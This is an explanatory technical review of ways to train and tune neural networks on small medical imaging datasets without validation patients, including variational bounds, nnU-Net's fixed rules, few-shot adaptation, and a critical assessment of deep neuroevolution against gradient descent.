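The first term of the bound is a sum over patients and the second is a sum over weights, and a network has far more weights than a hospital has patients. For example, if a network with 140,000 weights and 80 training patients gives every correct label a probability of 50%, fitting all the labels perfectly would raise the first term by 80 × 0.693, or about 55. But halving the variance of q for every weight, from a prior variance of 1, adds 0.097 per weight to the divergence, or about 13,500 in total. The bound is therefore higher if q stays close to the prior and the network learns little from the patients' data.

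Harvey and colleagues multiply the first term by the ratio of weights to training examples, which is 1,750 here. Fitting the labels can now improve the objective by up to 97,000, which more than offsets the penalty for the narrower curve. This has the same effect as pretending that the hospital has 1,750 copies of each patient's data.

This factor provably has the intended effect in a regression model simple enough to solve exactly. As the number of weights grows, the ordinary bound leaves q as wide as the prior, whatever the data. With the extra factor, q stays narrower than the prior, with half its variance if the signal and the noise have equal variance.

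The results were similar for neural networks. In one comparison, Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs in ten categories. The network with the better ordinary bound had a test accuracy of 28.6%, while the one with the better modified bound had a test accuracy of 87.3%.

The method also saves much computing time. For a penalty that pulls weights towards their pretrained values, the usual search covered 36 combinations of two penalty strengths at each of four learning rates. Those 144 runs took about 37 minutes each, or 88.5 hours in total. The modified bound needed only one run per learning rate, and the four runs took 2.2 hours in total. But the saving depends on the search being replaced. *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports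 a search of 16 hours for the same kind of penalty.

Accuracy was at least as good as with grid search on small training sets and similar on large ones. The smallest set had 100 photographs, about one for each of the hospital's patients. All the networks started from pretrained weights, where Twin is least reliable. But the tests used everyday photographs and news articles, and detecting faint signs of disease may require a different balance between the data and the prior.

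The learning rate doesn't appear in the bound, so it still has to be tuned with separate runs. Harvey and colleagues chose it by comparing the final value of the modified bound on the training set across these runs, so this step needed no validation patients either. They trained for a fixed 6,000 steps on images.

Harvey and colleagues also point out that, in a regression test, the method was too confident in its predictions far from the training data. This is unsurprising because the method counts each example many times. Overconfidence matters in a hospital, where an unusual scan should produce an uncertain prediction.

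### Stopping without validation patients

A stopping rule can also use the training set alone, for example by testing whether the remaining slope of the loss is larger than sampling error would produce. Suppose the derivative for one weight averages −0.25 over 80 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between patients. The standard error is 0.5/√80 = 0.056, so the slope is very unlikely to be due to chance. Later in training, the average is −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.034. A different 80 patients could easily have given a slope in the opposite direction, so further steps along it would mostly fit noise. A practical rule would combine this comparison over all the weights.

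Brigato and Mougiakakou list published stopping rules that use gradient signals, the convergence of models trained in parallel, or changes in how individual units respond to their inputs. They did not compare these rules with Twin, because a stopping rule ranks the epochs of one run, not runs with different settings. Their experiments therefore don't show how well these rules would work on small medical datasets.

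Rules based on standard errors also depend on counting patients correctly. If each of the 80 patients contributes 30 nearly identical slices and the rule treats all 2,400 images as independent, the standard error will be about 5.5 times too small, and training will continue long after the slope is indistinguishable from noise.

Stopping rules of this kind are directly relevant to Stember and Shalu's concern about networks that keep learning in the clinic. Training could pause when the slope is no larger than chance would produce, and resume when data from new patients raise it above that level. This would change how SGD is run without replacing it.

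### Settings worked out on other datasets

nnU-Net, a widely used tool for outlining organs and lesions, gets most of its settings from fixed rules. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, describe how it first summarises a dataset by properties such as the size of the scans, the physical distance between neighbouring points and the range of brightness. It then computes the settings that depend on them:

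- It resamples the scans to a common spacing, normally the median in the training set.
- It trains on blocks cut from the scans. The block starts at the size of the median scan and shrinks until the network fits into the graphics card's memory.
- The size and spacing of the block determine how many times the network halves the resolution, and therefore how many layers it has.
- Any spare memory goes to a larger mini-batch, up to 5% of all the points in the training set, a limit intended to prevent overfitting. With 20 scans of equal size, that is the equivalent of one whole scan.

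Other settings are the same for every dataset. nnU-Net uses SGD with a momentum of 0.99 and a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and falls almost linearly to zero. Training lasts 1,000 epochs of 250 mini-batches, or 250,000 updates, with heavy augmentation and no early stopping.

Isensee and colleagues developed nnU-Net's rules on ten datasets and then applied them unchanged to others. nnU-Net set a new best result for 29 of the 49 structures to be outlined across 19 datasets. The datasets not used in development included sets of 30 abdominal CT scans, 40 chest CT scans and 50 prostate MRI scans. SGD with a preset training time can therefore do very well on a few dozen scans, at least for outlining, where each scan provides labels for millions of points.

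nnU-Net doesn't avoid held-out data entirely. It uses five-fold cross-validation to choose between two- and three-dimensional versions of the network, and to decide whether to delete small stray regions from the outlines. This costs no training patients, since all five networks contribute to the final outline. A hospital could even skip the choice and use the full-resolution three-dimensional version, which was the best overall.

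nnU-Net's rules still depend on tuning, but that tuning used data from other hospitals' patients. Settings borrowed from another dataset can work poorly, as Huang and colleagues found. nnU-Net has two advantages over simply borrowing settings. Its developers checked their choices on ten varied datasets, and its rules adapt the network to each new dataset.

### How the fixed rules have held up

nnU-Net's developers have since compared it with newer designs. In *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024), they tested 19 methods on six datasets. On 489 kidney scans, the original nnU-Net had a Dice score of 0.860. Four designs based on transformers, a newer type of network, scored between 0.759 and 0.846, although they ran within the same framework. The best result, 0.887, came from a larger version of nnU-Net. On the smallest dataset, 30 abdominal scans, each method's scores varied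 more between folds than the methods differed from one another, so that dataset could not show which was best.

A search for better settings can still improve on nnU-Net's rules. *Auto-nnU-Net* (2025) tuned the settings and the architecture separately for each of ten datasets from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, the collection nnU-Net's developers had used to work out their rules. This substantially improved the results on six datasets and made little difference on the other four, so the rules were not optimal even for that collection.

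Pretraining is now a stronger challenge to nnU-Net than new architectures are. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) compared nnU-Net, trained from scratch on each dataset, with several pretrained models on 34 segmentation datasets. No existing pretrained model beat nnU-Net on average, but the paper's new model, pretrained on 2.1 million scans, beat it by 0.019 on the Dice scale. Many of the researchers had also developed nnU-Net, so they had an interest in both models doing well, and they released the new one as part of nnU-Net.

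Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, got a clearer result in favour of pretraining. They adapted DINOv2, a model pretrained on 142 million photographs, to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, and compared it with two networks trained from scratch according to nnU-Net's recipe. The pretrained model did better on all eight external test sets, and its advantage grew as the training set shrank, most clearly for polyps. On new images from the training source, the networks trained from scratch performed about as well when they had plenty of data, and drew more precise boundaries. Kutlusan and Li tuned those networks themselves instead of letting nnU-Net configure them, so the experiment is better evidence about starting weights than about fixed rules.

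nnU-Net outlines structures and doesn't diagnose patients, so the imaginary hospital could not use it directly for a yes/no answer. It could follow the same strategy by fixing its settings on several public datasets of similar scans before it trains on its own patients.

### Adapting a frozen model to a few examples

A vision-language model consists of an image network and a text network, pretrained together on images and their descriptions. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and a scan's list should resemble that of a matching description. The model can therefore perform zero-shot classification, in which it classifies a scan without labelled examples by comparing it with a written description of each disease. Few-shot adaptation improves on this by using a few labelled scans per category, usually with both networks frozen.

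*Few-Shot, Now for Real* (Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) objected to how researchers had tested few-shot methods. Many earlier tests used a validation set as large as the training set, which doubles the number of labelled scans a hospital needs. Earlier tests also supplied the same number of examples for every category, although some diseases are far rarer than others. With realistic sampling, some categories may have no examples. A disease that affects 2% of patients has a 67% chance of being absent from a random sample of 20.

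Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested adaptation methods on nine tasks involving tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest radiographs. They fixed every method's settings in advance and used an average of four examples per category. The figures are accuracies averaged over categories, so rare diseases count as much as common ones:

| Method | Equal numbers per category | Realistic numbers |
|---|---|---|
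| Zero-shot, no adaptation | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Linear classifier | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| Tip-Adapter, without training | 60.8% | 37.7% |
| Tip-Adapter, with training | 63.1% | 50.0% |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0% | 60.2% |

Every method lost accuracy under realistic conditions. Tip-Adapter, which compares a new scan with stored examples, did no better than the unadapted model, and its training-free version did far worse, so avoiding gradient descent does not by itself prevent the loss.

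SS-Text+, the method that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose, also works without gradient descent. It represents each category by a single list of numbers, called a prototype, and assigns a scan to the category whose prototype it matches best. Their formulas for the prototype simplify to

prototype = t + (k²/n) v̄

where t represents the written description, v̄ is the average of the category's k example scans, and n is the total number of examples in all categories. With 20 examples in total, a category with ten of them gives the scans a weight of 5, against 1 for the text. With two examples the weight is 0.2, and with none the prototype relies entirely on the text. A final adjustment, meant to keep the prototypes apart, added 0.7 points in a test with 16 examples per category.

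The formula doesn't require choosing a learning rate or training time. But Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared several ways of weighting the text on these same tasks, so they may have tuned the method slightly to those tasks. The results are also modest in absolute terms, with accuracy of only 44% on chest radiographs.

They also found that a few extra labelled scans per category improved accuracy more when added to the training set, with preset settings, than when used for tuning. They tested this with a linear classifier and equal numbers of scans per category. Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tuning, but they had hundreds of validation images and trained whole networks, which are more sensitive to their settings than a linear classifier on frozen features.

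*TCLA* (Jiang and Zhou, 2026) describes a later method that also avoids training and uses preset settings. On radiographs for tuberculosis, one example per category raised accuracy from 64.4% to 73.6%, and 16 examples raised it to 81.7%. On CT scans for COVID-19, however, one example per category lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.2% without adaptation to 79.7%. Jiang and Zhou used equal numbers of examples per category, so they did not test the method under the conditions that hurt the earlier ones.

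### What still requires held-out patients

SGD evidently doesn't always need a validation set, and a hospital that does without one can test its network with less computing. In nested cross-validation, most of the computing goes into the inner search for settings. With Twin and ten settings to compare, the hospital would train ten networks on 80 patients, choose one from the training results and test it on the remaining 20. Repeating this with each of the five groups of 20 as the test group takes 50 networks. The hospital would then train ten more on all 100 patients and choose one for clinical use. The total is 60 networks instead of 306. If each takes 20 minutes to train, that is 20 hours instead of about four days. Choosing the settings can't inflate the test score, because the choice never involves the patients in the test group.

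Choosing the cut-off for calling a scan positive still requires patients the network hasn't trained on. A network that fits all its training patients gives nearly all of them a probability close to 0 or 1, so almost any cut-off separates them perfectly. More of the new patients will get probabilities in between, and the number of cases a given cut-off misses depends on how the new patients' probabilities are distributed.

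These methods also cannot replace the test set. In the example grid, five of the six networks classified every training patient correctly, but that doesn't measure how often they would misclassify new patients. A small weight norm or a high bound helps to rank networks, but even the best one may still be useless if the scans contain too little information. Brigato and Mougiakakou needed test images to find that Twin does worse on pneumonia and with some pretrained weights.

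## Replacing gradient descent with evolution or random search

Stember and Shalu replace SGD with deep neuroevolution (DNE), which changes a network's weights at random and keeps the changes that raise its score on the training set. A hospital could adopt DNE without changing its scans, labels or convolutional network. The evidence for DNE comes from a few small experiments by one group. Other teams' experiments with random search address the wider question of whether SGD causes overfitting.

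### One generation of DNE

DNE begins with a single network, the parent, which has random weights w. In the 2021 experiment by Stember and Shalu, each generation had four steps:

- The computer drew 20 lists of random numbers. Each list, written ε, had one number per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Each list produced two "children", one with weights w + σε and one with weights w − σε, for a total of 40. The number σ sets the size of the mutations.
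- Each child classified the 80 training images, and its score was the number it got right.
- The computer ranked the children by score and moved the parent's weights towards those of the best ones. It then discarded the children and began again from the new parent.

The update in the last step is

w ← w + (η/(40σ)) Σ s r ε

The sum runs over the 40 children. For each child, s is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its mutation, and r is its share of the influence on the parent. The learning rate η was 0.1.

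The 2021 formula for r can't be right as printed, because it takes the logarithm of zero for the best child. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detecting Choroidal Metastases on MRI via Evolutionary Strategies* (McRae-Posani, Holodny and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by a team that includes both men, has a formula that works if it is applied to the children's ranks. With 40 children, the one in kth place gets a share of the influence proportional to log₂(21/k), and the bottom half get nothing. The best child then has 16%, the second 13% and the tenth 4%. Children with equal scores get equal shares.

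### How the update estimates a gradient

Purkayastha and colleagues argue that DNE searches better than SGD because "neither the training set nor the current weights influence DNE's weight updates". That is true of the random mutations, but the parent's update depends on the training labels. The labels determine the children's scores, and the parent moves according to how those scores rank.

The update is in fact a rough estimate of a gradient. Let F(w) be the training score of a network with weights w. The smoothed score, J(w) = E[F(w + σε)], is the average score of networks scattered around w in a bell curve of width σ. Its gradient is

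∇J(w) = (1/2σ) E[(F(w + σε) − F(w − σε)) ε]

Changing w shifts the bell curve, so the curve's height at the point w + σε changes at a rate of ε/σ times that height. The gradient is therefore E[F(w + σε) ε]/σ. Since −ε is as likely as ε, averaging the expressions for the two signs gives the formula above.

Suppose that a network with one weight, w, classifies 61 training patients correctly if w is above 1 and 60 otherwise. At w = 0.8 the slope of the score is zero, so it gives no direction for changing w. Each pair of children has weights w + σε and w − σε. With σ = 0.5, a pair with ε = 1 has weights of 1.3 and 0.3 and scores of 61 and 60, so its estimate of the slope is (61 − 60) × 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1. A pair with ε = 0.2 has weights of 0.9 and 0.7, which both score 60, so its estimate is 0. Over many pairs the estimates average 0.74, which is the slope of the smoothed score.

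DNE averages over 20 pairs and uses shares based on rank instead of scores, so strictly speaking it optimizes a smoothed version of the ranking rather than of the accuracy. McRae-Posani and colleagues describe the update as a gradient estimate and say it is based on a gradient-approximation method from 1992.

DNE still differs from ordinary SGD in two ways. It scores networks by accuracy, whereas SGD normally lowers the cross-entropy loss, so an experiment comparing them changes the objective as well as the optimiser. DNE's estimate of the update direction is also extremely noisy. Each update combines 20 random directions in a space of 140,000 dimensions, which typically capture only about 1.2% of the length of any given gradient. Nearly all of each step is therefore noise, which helps to explain why training took more than 50,000 generations. With 40 children per generation, each tested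 on 80 images, that is more than 160 million predictions. Stember and Shalu list the long training time as a drawback and plan to add directions derived from SGD to shorten it.

The noise may also help the final network generalise. The parent tends to keep moving as long as some children make mistakes that others avoid. When it settles, nearly all its children classify every training patient correctly, so the final network tolerates random changes of size σ in its weights. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that this tolerance often goes with good generalisation, but that researchers still debate whether it is a cause. Gradient descent can also provide this tolerance. Harvey and colleagues, for instance, used gradients to train networks whose weights varied randomly, following a bell curve.

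### Random mutations that average to gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) proved a closer connection for a simpler kind of neuroevolution that needs only one network. At each step, the method mutates the network by adding a random number with variance σ² to each weight. It keeps the mutation if the loss doesn't rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔL) if the loss rises by ΔL. A larger β makes the method less likely to keep a mutation that raises the loss.

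The argument is short for a network with one weight, where the loss has a small upward slope g:

- A mutation of −ε lowers the loss, so the network always keeps it.
- A mutation of +ε raises the loss by about gε, so the network keeps it with probability of about 1 − βgε.
- The two mutations are equally likely, so the average move is ½(−ε) + ½ε(1 − βgε) = −½βgε².
- Averaging over mutations of all sizes replaces ε² with σ², which gives −(βσ²/2)g.

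That is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, which is 0.005 when σ = 0.01 and β = 100. If the selection rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network still follows the gradient downhill on average, but the step length no longer depends on the slope.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, they ran neuroevolution 100 times from the same starting point. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of their weights was almost identical to those gradient descent produced. Whitelam and colleagues conclude that where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce networks that generalise equally well.

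The proof does not cover DNE, which ranks a population of children. It also assumes mutations small enough for the loss to change smoothly, whereas accuracy changes in jumps. With larger mutations, the simulated networks stopped following gradient descent but could still learn. DNE could therefore generalise differently from SGD, but random mutations alone can't explain the difference.

### Settings and guarantees

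DNE has at least four settings of its own: σ, the learning rate, the number of children and the number of generations. Stember and Shalu give values for all of them except σ, which matters a great deal. If σ were reduced from 0.5 to 0.05 in the one-weight example, a child would need a mutation of four standard deviations to cross the threshold. All 40 children would tie in almost every generation, leaving no basis for updating the parent. In a large network, too high a σ would scramble every child's predictions.

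Stember and Shalu report that they did no particular tuning, and they claim that DNE is certain to reach a global optimum whatever its learning rate. That can't be true of every learning rate, since at zero the parent would never move. McRae-Posani and colleagues later used a grid search to choose their settings, including a learning rate of 0.12 and 40 pairs of children. They describe a training set and a test set but no patients set aside for this search, so it may have relied on test scores. DNE therefore doesn't remove the need for tuning that Stember and Shalu criticize in SGD.

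The claim about global optima is also weak. Stember and Shalu support it with a textbook on convex optimisation, although their complaint about SGD is that real loss surfaces are not convex. They add that the parent stops moving at the global optimum because the children all get the same score and each pair of mutations cancels out. But the mutations also cancel out wherever all the children tie, even if each misclassifies 20 patients. Whitelam and colleagues say their own method is not guaranteed to reach the lowest loss if it rejects every harmful mutation.

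Even a true guarantee would do little for new patients, because the global optimum in question is only a perfect training score.

### Telling MRI images apart

The images in the 2021 experiment were middle slices from a public collection of brain tumour scans. Stember and Shalu trained the network on 80 images from 20 patients and tested it on 80 images from another 20 patients. After 20 hours of training, the network correctly identified the type of every MRI image in both sets.

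At each generation, Stember and Shalu tested the parent network and its 40 children, and plotted the highest of the 41 test scores. If 41 networks were each right about 97% of images and made their mistakes independently, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them got all 80 test images right. The children closely resemble their parent and share most of its mistakes, so the plotted score is probably exaggerated by much less than this calculation suggests. Still, a hospital can use only one network, and it can't choose that network by its score on future patients. The parent's score would have been a fairer measure, though still uncertain with only 20 test patients.

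The experiment also didn't compare DNE with an ordinary network trained by SGD. The comparison network was a reinforcement learner, which used SGD to learn from rewards for its guesses. Stember and Shalu list its test accuracy as 99%, which on 80 images is about one image short of 100%. They also cite an earlier study in which a pretrained network reached 100% on the same kind of task, though with more training images, so SGD can evidently learn the task. The experiment shows that DNE can train a small network on an easy task, but gives almost no reason to prefer it to SGD.

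### Neuroblastoma metastases

The experiment by Purkayastha and colleagues is much stronger evidence. They trained networks to distinguish normal brain scans from scans with neuroblastoma metastases, using 60 images for training and another 60 for testing. Deep neuroevolution (DNE) classified 97% of the test images correctly. The same network trained by SGD from random weights had high training accuracy but only 48% test accuracy, about the same as guessing. VGG16, a large network pretrained on photographs, reached 57% on the test images after the researchers trained new final layers with Adam, a variant of SGD.

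The images came from 58 institutions, and their origin was strongly linked to the diagnosis:

| Images | Home hospital | Other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Training, normal | 30 | 0 |
| Training, metastasis | 8 | 22 |
| Test, normal | 1 | 29 |
| Test, metastasis | 9 | 21 |

A network could have learned to label every outside scan a metastasis and every home scan normal. That rule is right for 52 of the 60 training images (87%) but only 22 of the 60 test images (37%).

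DNE did not follow the rule. It made two mistakes, one in each class, both on scans from other institutions. It therefore correctly classified all but one of the normal outside scans, although its training set contained none. This is what we would expect if it had learned to detect the metastases.

The published figures for VGG16, one of the networks trained by gradient descent, suggest that it did not fail because it took the shortcut, although some of the figures appear to be mislabelled. Purkayastha and colleagues report a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 55%. In a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans, about 58% of VGG16's positive results would then be correct, but the paper reports 34%. The figures fit to within a percentage point if sensitivity was swapped with the share of positive results that are correct, and specificity with the share of negative results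 that are correct. In that case, VGG16 correctly classified 10 of the 30 images in one class and 24 of the 30 in the other.

It is less certain which class was "positive" and which was "negative". The separate figures for outside scans fit only if the "positive" class had 29 of them and the "negative" class had 21. In the table of origins, the class with 29 is the normal scans. If the table is right, "positive" means normal, and VGG16 recognised 10 normal scans and 24 metastases. If the table's two test rows were swapped by mistake, VGG16 recognised 24 normal scans and 10 metastases, and the rule based on origin would score 63% in testing instead of 37%.

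VGG16's predictions depended little on the origin of the scan in either case:

| | Outside scans called metastasis | Home scans called metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, table of origins correct | 36 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
| VGG16, test rows reversed | 14 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Rule based on origin | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

The shortcut therefore doesn't explain VGG16's poor result. Overfitting doesn't either, since Purkayastha and colleagues report that VGG16 underfitted the training set. They blame a mismatch between photographs and brain scans, but too little training is another possibility. The new layers had 263,169 adjustable weights, which should be ample for 60 images, but the learning rate was only 0.0001. With mini-batches of 32, each epoch consisted of two updates, so 100 epochs would have made only 200. Only the network trained from random weights fits the account of SGD overfitting a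 small dataset, and without comparable figures, it is unclear whether that network relied on the scans' origin.

### How far to trust the difference

DNE's lead of 40 percentage points over VGG16 is too large to be due to chance. The published p-value of 3 in a million is consistent with 26 images that only DNE classified correctly and 2 that only VGG16 did. DNE's 97% accuracy may again be the best score among 41 networks, since the paper refers readers to the earlier work for details of the method. But picking the best of 41 networks with an accuracy of 57% could not produce a score near 97%.

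The weak part of the comparison is its SGD baselines. Purkayastha and colleagues report no search for a good learning rate or weight decay for the network they trained from random weights. The benchmark by Brigato and colleagues showed that such a search can raise accuracy considerably. Purkayastha and colleagues trained VGG16 until its results on held-out images clearly diverged, and they did not try unfreezing its earlier layers or using weights pretrained on medical scans. Better baselines would probably have narrowed the gap, though a gain of 40 points from tuning alone would be unusual.

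The task was also easier than screening patients. For each patient with metastases, the researchers chose the slice that showed the largest part of the lesions, so the network never had to search a whole scan. To support the claim that DNE focused on the lesions, they show heatmaps of two test images, which are too few to establish a pattern.

Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the method. Stember and Shalu sought a provisional patent based on the 2021 work, and two members of the neuroblastoma team obtained provisional patents for the company Authora. These interests don't invalidate the results, but they make independent confirmation more important. In 2024, Purkayastha, Shalu and colleagues published the neuroblastoma work in a journal as *Evolutionary Strategies AI Addresses Multiple Technical Challenges in Deep Learning Deployment*. The journal version adds an author,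 Andrei Holodny of the same cancer centre, and still presents the work as a proof of principle.

### Later experiments by the same group

Stember, Young and Shalu (2022), in *Direct evaluation of progression or regression of disease burden*, used DNE to judge whether brain metastases had grown or shrunk between two scans. They trained on 50 pairs of scans, tested on 50, and again reported 100% accuracy on both sets. The plotted test score was again the best of 41. They did not train a comparison network by gradient descent.

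The paper describes DNE as "impervious to overfitting", but the experiment can't support that claim. The researchers selected the scan pairs with the greatest change and excluded mixed responses, so the test contained only clear cases. Most patients whose metastases shrank had also received radiotherapy to the whole brain between the two scans, while most of the others received it only after the second. If the treatment left other visible traces, a network could have used those instead of the metastases. Parts of the text also seem to come from the 2021 paper. The training time is the same to the minute, and a caption gives a perfect training score as 80 out of 80, although there were only 50 pairs.

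The 2024 study by McRae-Posani and colleagues did include a network trained by SGD. The task was to detect choroidal metastases, which are tumours at the back of the eye, in MRI images of 33 patients with a tumour and 33 without. The researchers divided the images into two groups, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped them. They reported 93% accuracy for the best DNE network.

To measure uncertainty, they also saved many DNE networks that classified every training image correctly, and checked how often those networks agreed about each test image. For the network trained by SGD, they made repeated predictions with dropout switched on. They counted a prediction as certain if roughly 97% or more of the votes agreed:

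| Test images | DNE | SGD with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 22 | 25 |
| Uncertain | 36 | 12 |
| Certain and wrong | 8 | 29 |

DNE did better here, mainly because its networks gave conflicting predictions for difficult images instead of confident wrong ones. But the table shows that 93% overstates the accuracy of a typical DNE network. Nearly all the saved networks misclassified the same eight images, so their average accuracy can't have exceeded 88%, even if they had classified every uncertain image correctly. All of them had perfect training scores, so DNE overfitted this training set to some extent.

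The comparison again puts SGD at a disadvantage. The researchers trained the SGD network for 5,000 epochs from random weights and mention no early stopping. They chose the architecture because it worked better in their experiments with DNE, then added dropout for the SGD version.

The group continued with this task in *Two-Step Fully Automated Classification of Choroidal Metastases on MRI* (Stember, McRae-Posani and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that first finds the eye sockets in a brain scan, so that nobody has to crop the images by hand. No independent team appears to have replicated any of the group's DNE results. Other researchers have used evolution in radiology to choose a network's architecture and settings, but they still trained the weights with SGD.

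The MRI sequence experiment would be the easiest to repeat because its images are public, although a new team would have to guess σ. Repeating the neuroblastoma study would be more informative. The new study should tune SGD and DNE with equal effort, start both from the same pretrained weights, run each with several random seeds, and report the score of one network chosen without using the test set.

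### Random networks that fit the training set

In Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 handwritten digits, networks found by drawing weights at random until they fit the training set did worse on new examples than properly initialized networks trained with SGD. If SGD caused overfitting, the randomly drawn networks should have done better.

Peleg and Hein also tried starting SGD from the random networks. These networks already fitted all 16 training digits, but SGD still raised their accuracy on new digits in almost every case. As SGD continues to lower the loss, it tends to increase the margin, which is roughly how much an image would have to change before its classification changed.

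This kind of search soon becomes impossible. Random guessing would label 30 digits from ten categories correctly only once in 10³⁰ attempts. Pakman and colleagues used a method from physics to make the search practical for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The method changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how common each combination is, so the researchers could find the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set perfectly.

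They compared this figure with the results of gradient training, using either the whole training set or a mini-batch at each step. These are the test accuracies for their basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%:

| Training images | Typical random network | Gradient descent, whole set | SGD, mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
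| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

All the random networks classified their training images perfectly, but with 30 training images, a typical one misclassified more than two-thirds of new digits. Gradient descent did about twice as well. Across three networks and two image collections, it led by 17 to 30 points with 30 training images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. In these experiments, gradient descent therefore helped most when data was scarcest, the opposite of what Stember and Shalu's criticism implies.

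Pakman and colleagues explain that networks can fit a small training set perfectly in a huge variety of ways, most of which do poorly on new data, and that gradient training finds unusually good ones. As the training set grows, the perfect fits become more alike, so the training method matters less. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a study that used larger training sets and found that typical random networks did about as well as those trained by SGD.

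### Width and depth

The advantage of gradient descent also depends on the shape of the network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved this for a simplified problem called matrix factorisation. The aim is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Their experiments used 15 measurements to recover a five-by-five table, which has 25 entries. Recovery is possible with so few measurements because every row of the table is a multiple of the same row.

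The model multiplies several matrices of weights together to produce its own table. The number of matrices is the model's depth, and their size is its width. Alexander and colleagues studied drawing weights at random until the model's table closely matches the measurements.

As the width grows, a random model that fits the measurements provably becomes no better at predicting new ones than a random model that ignores them. This happens because the entries of the model's table become almost independent, so matching some combinations of entries does not help predict the rest. For a model with two grids, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the hidden table well if it starts from small enough weights. Together, these results prove that a learner in this setting needs gradient descent, or something with a similar preference, to generalise.

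Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random grids together nearly always gives something close to a table whose rows are all multiples of one row. The hidden table also has that form, so a deep random model that fits the measurements usually predicts new ones well. Alexander and colleagues proved that its chance of failing falls at least as fast as one over the depth. Random search succeeds in this case because the architecture makes the right kind of solution more likely.

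These theorems apply only above some unspecified width or depth. The depth result also assumes a model without the non-linear steps of a real neural network. Experiments with digits haven't confirmed either pattern consistently. Peleg and Hein found that extra depth made random networks worse, while Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects of depth and some benefit from width.

### What random search implies for DNE

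None of these random-search experiments used medical scans, and binary weights are unusual in practice. Random sampling also makes no use of failed attempts, whereas DNE uses each generation's scores to guide the next. DNE could therefore find better networks than random sampling, but these experiments can't show whether it would beat SGD.

Stember and Shalu attribute overfitting to the way SGD follows gradients, which would be a reason to expect deep neuroevolution (DNE) to generalise better. That reason is undermined by the finding that networks chosen without any gradients overfitted small training sets more than networks trained with SGD. If DNE does generalise better, the explanation is probably something more specific, such as its tolerance of random changes in the weights or its use of accuracy instead of cross-entropy.

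Peleg and Hein's narrowest network did much better on new digits when they trained it on 400 digits than when they trained it on a few. The network therefore has weight settings that work well on new digits and also fit the smaller training sets, but SGD does not find them when it has only a few examples. Peleg and Hein suggest that a different optimiser might. Stember and Shalu recommend small networks for clinical use, so it would be sensible to test DNE against a well-tuned SGD on networks of this kind.

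### Predicting without training at the hospital

TabPFN also requires no gradient steps at the hospital. It is a transformer for tables of data, pretrained on millions of artificial tables, each with its own relation between the features and the labels. The hospital gives it a table of labelled patients and the features of a new patient, and TabPFN returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. Its weights stay fixed, so the hospital has no learning rate or training time to choose.

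TabPFN can't read scans directly, so the hospital must first convert each one into a row of numbers, such as the volume and brightness of a tumour, or the features from a frozen pretrained network. The hospital can also overfit by trying many sets of features and keeping the one with the best score. TabPFN's abilities also come from gradient descent, which its developers used to pretrain it.

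## Deploying and updating the network in hospitals

After training and testing a network, a hospital still has to keep it working as its scanners and patients change. Stember and Shalu's third criticism of SGD concerns this stage. They want a network that adapts in an "essentially never-ending manner", but a training time chosen on a validation set has to be measured from a starting point, and never-ending adaptation has none. By the same reasoning, every new scanner or hospital would need its own labelled patients for tuning.

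Their experiment tested none of this, because they didn't switch scanners partway through or update the network afterwards.

### Whether endless learning needs a training time

Training time matters for SGD mainly because SGD has to reuse the same patients when the dataset is small. A network that learns from a stream of patients, using each one once, doesn't need a stopping time to prevent the kind of overfitting that Advani and Saxe studied. It instead needs a setting that controls how quickly it forgets.

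Suppose a single weight w tracks the average brightness of healthy tissue, so that the hospital can standardise its scans. With the loss ½(w − x)² for a patient of brightness x, one step of SGD is

w ← (1 − η)w + ηx

With a learning rate of η, each new patient multiplies the influence of all earlier patients by 1 − η. At a rate of 0.05, a patient's influence halves after about 14 more patients, and w is as noisy as a plain average of 39 patients. At a rate of 0.01, the influence halves after 69 patients, and w is as noisy as an average of 199. The higher rate adapts faster to a new scanner but gives a less reliable estimate. The same trade-off would apply to deep neuroevolution (DNE), because somebody would have to decide how many recent patients count towards each child's score.

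New cases of a rare disease also arrive very slowly. If a hospital confirms one a month, collecting 14 takes more than a year. To learn anything sooner, the network would have to train on the same patients more than once, and the training time would matter again.

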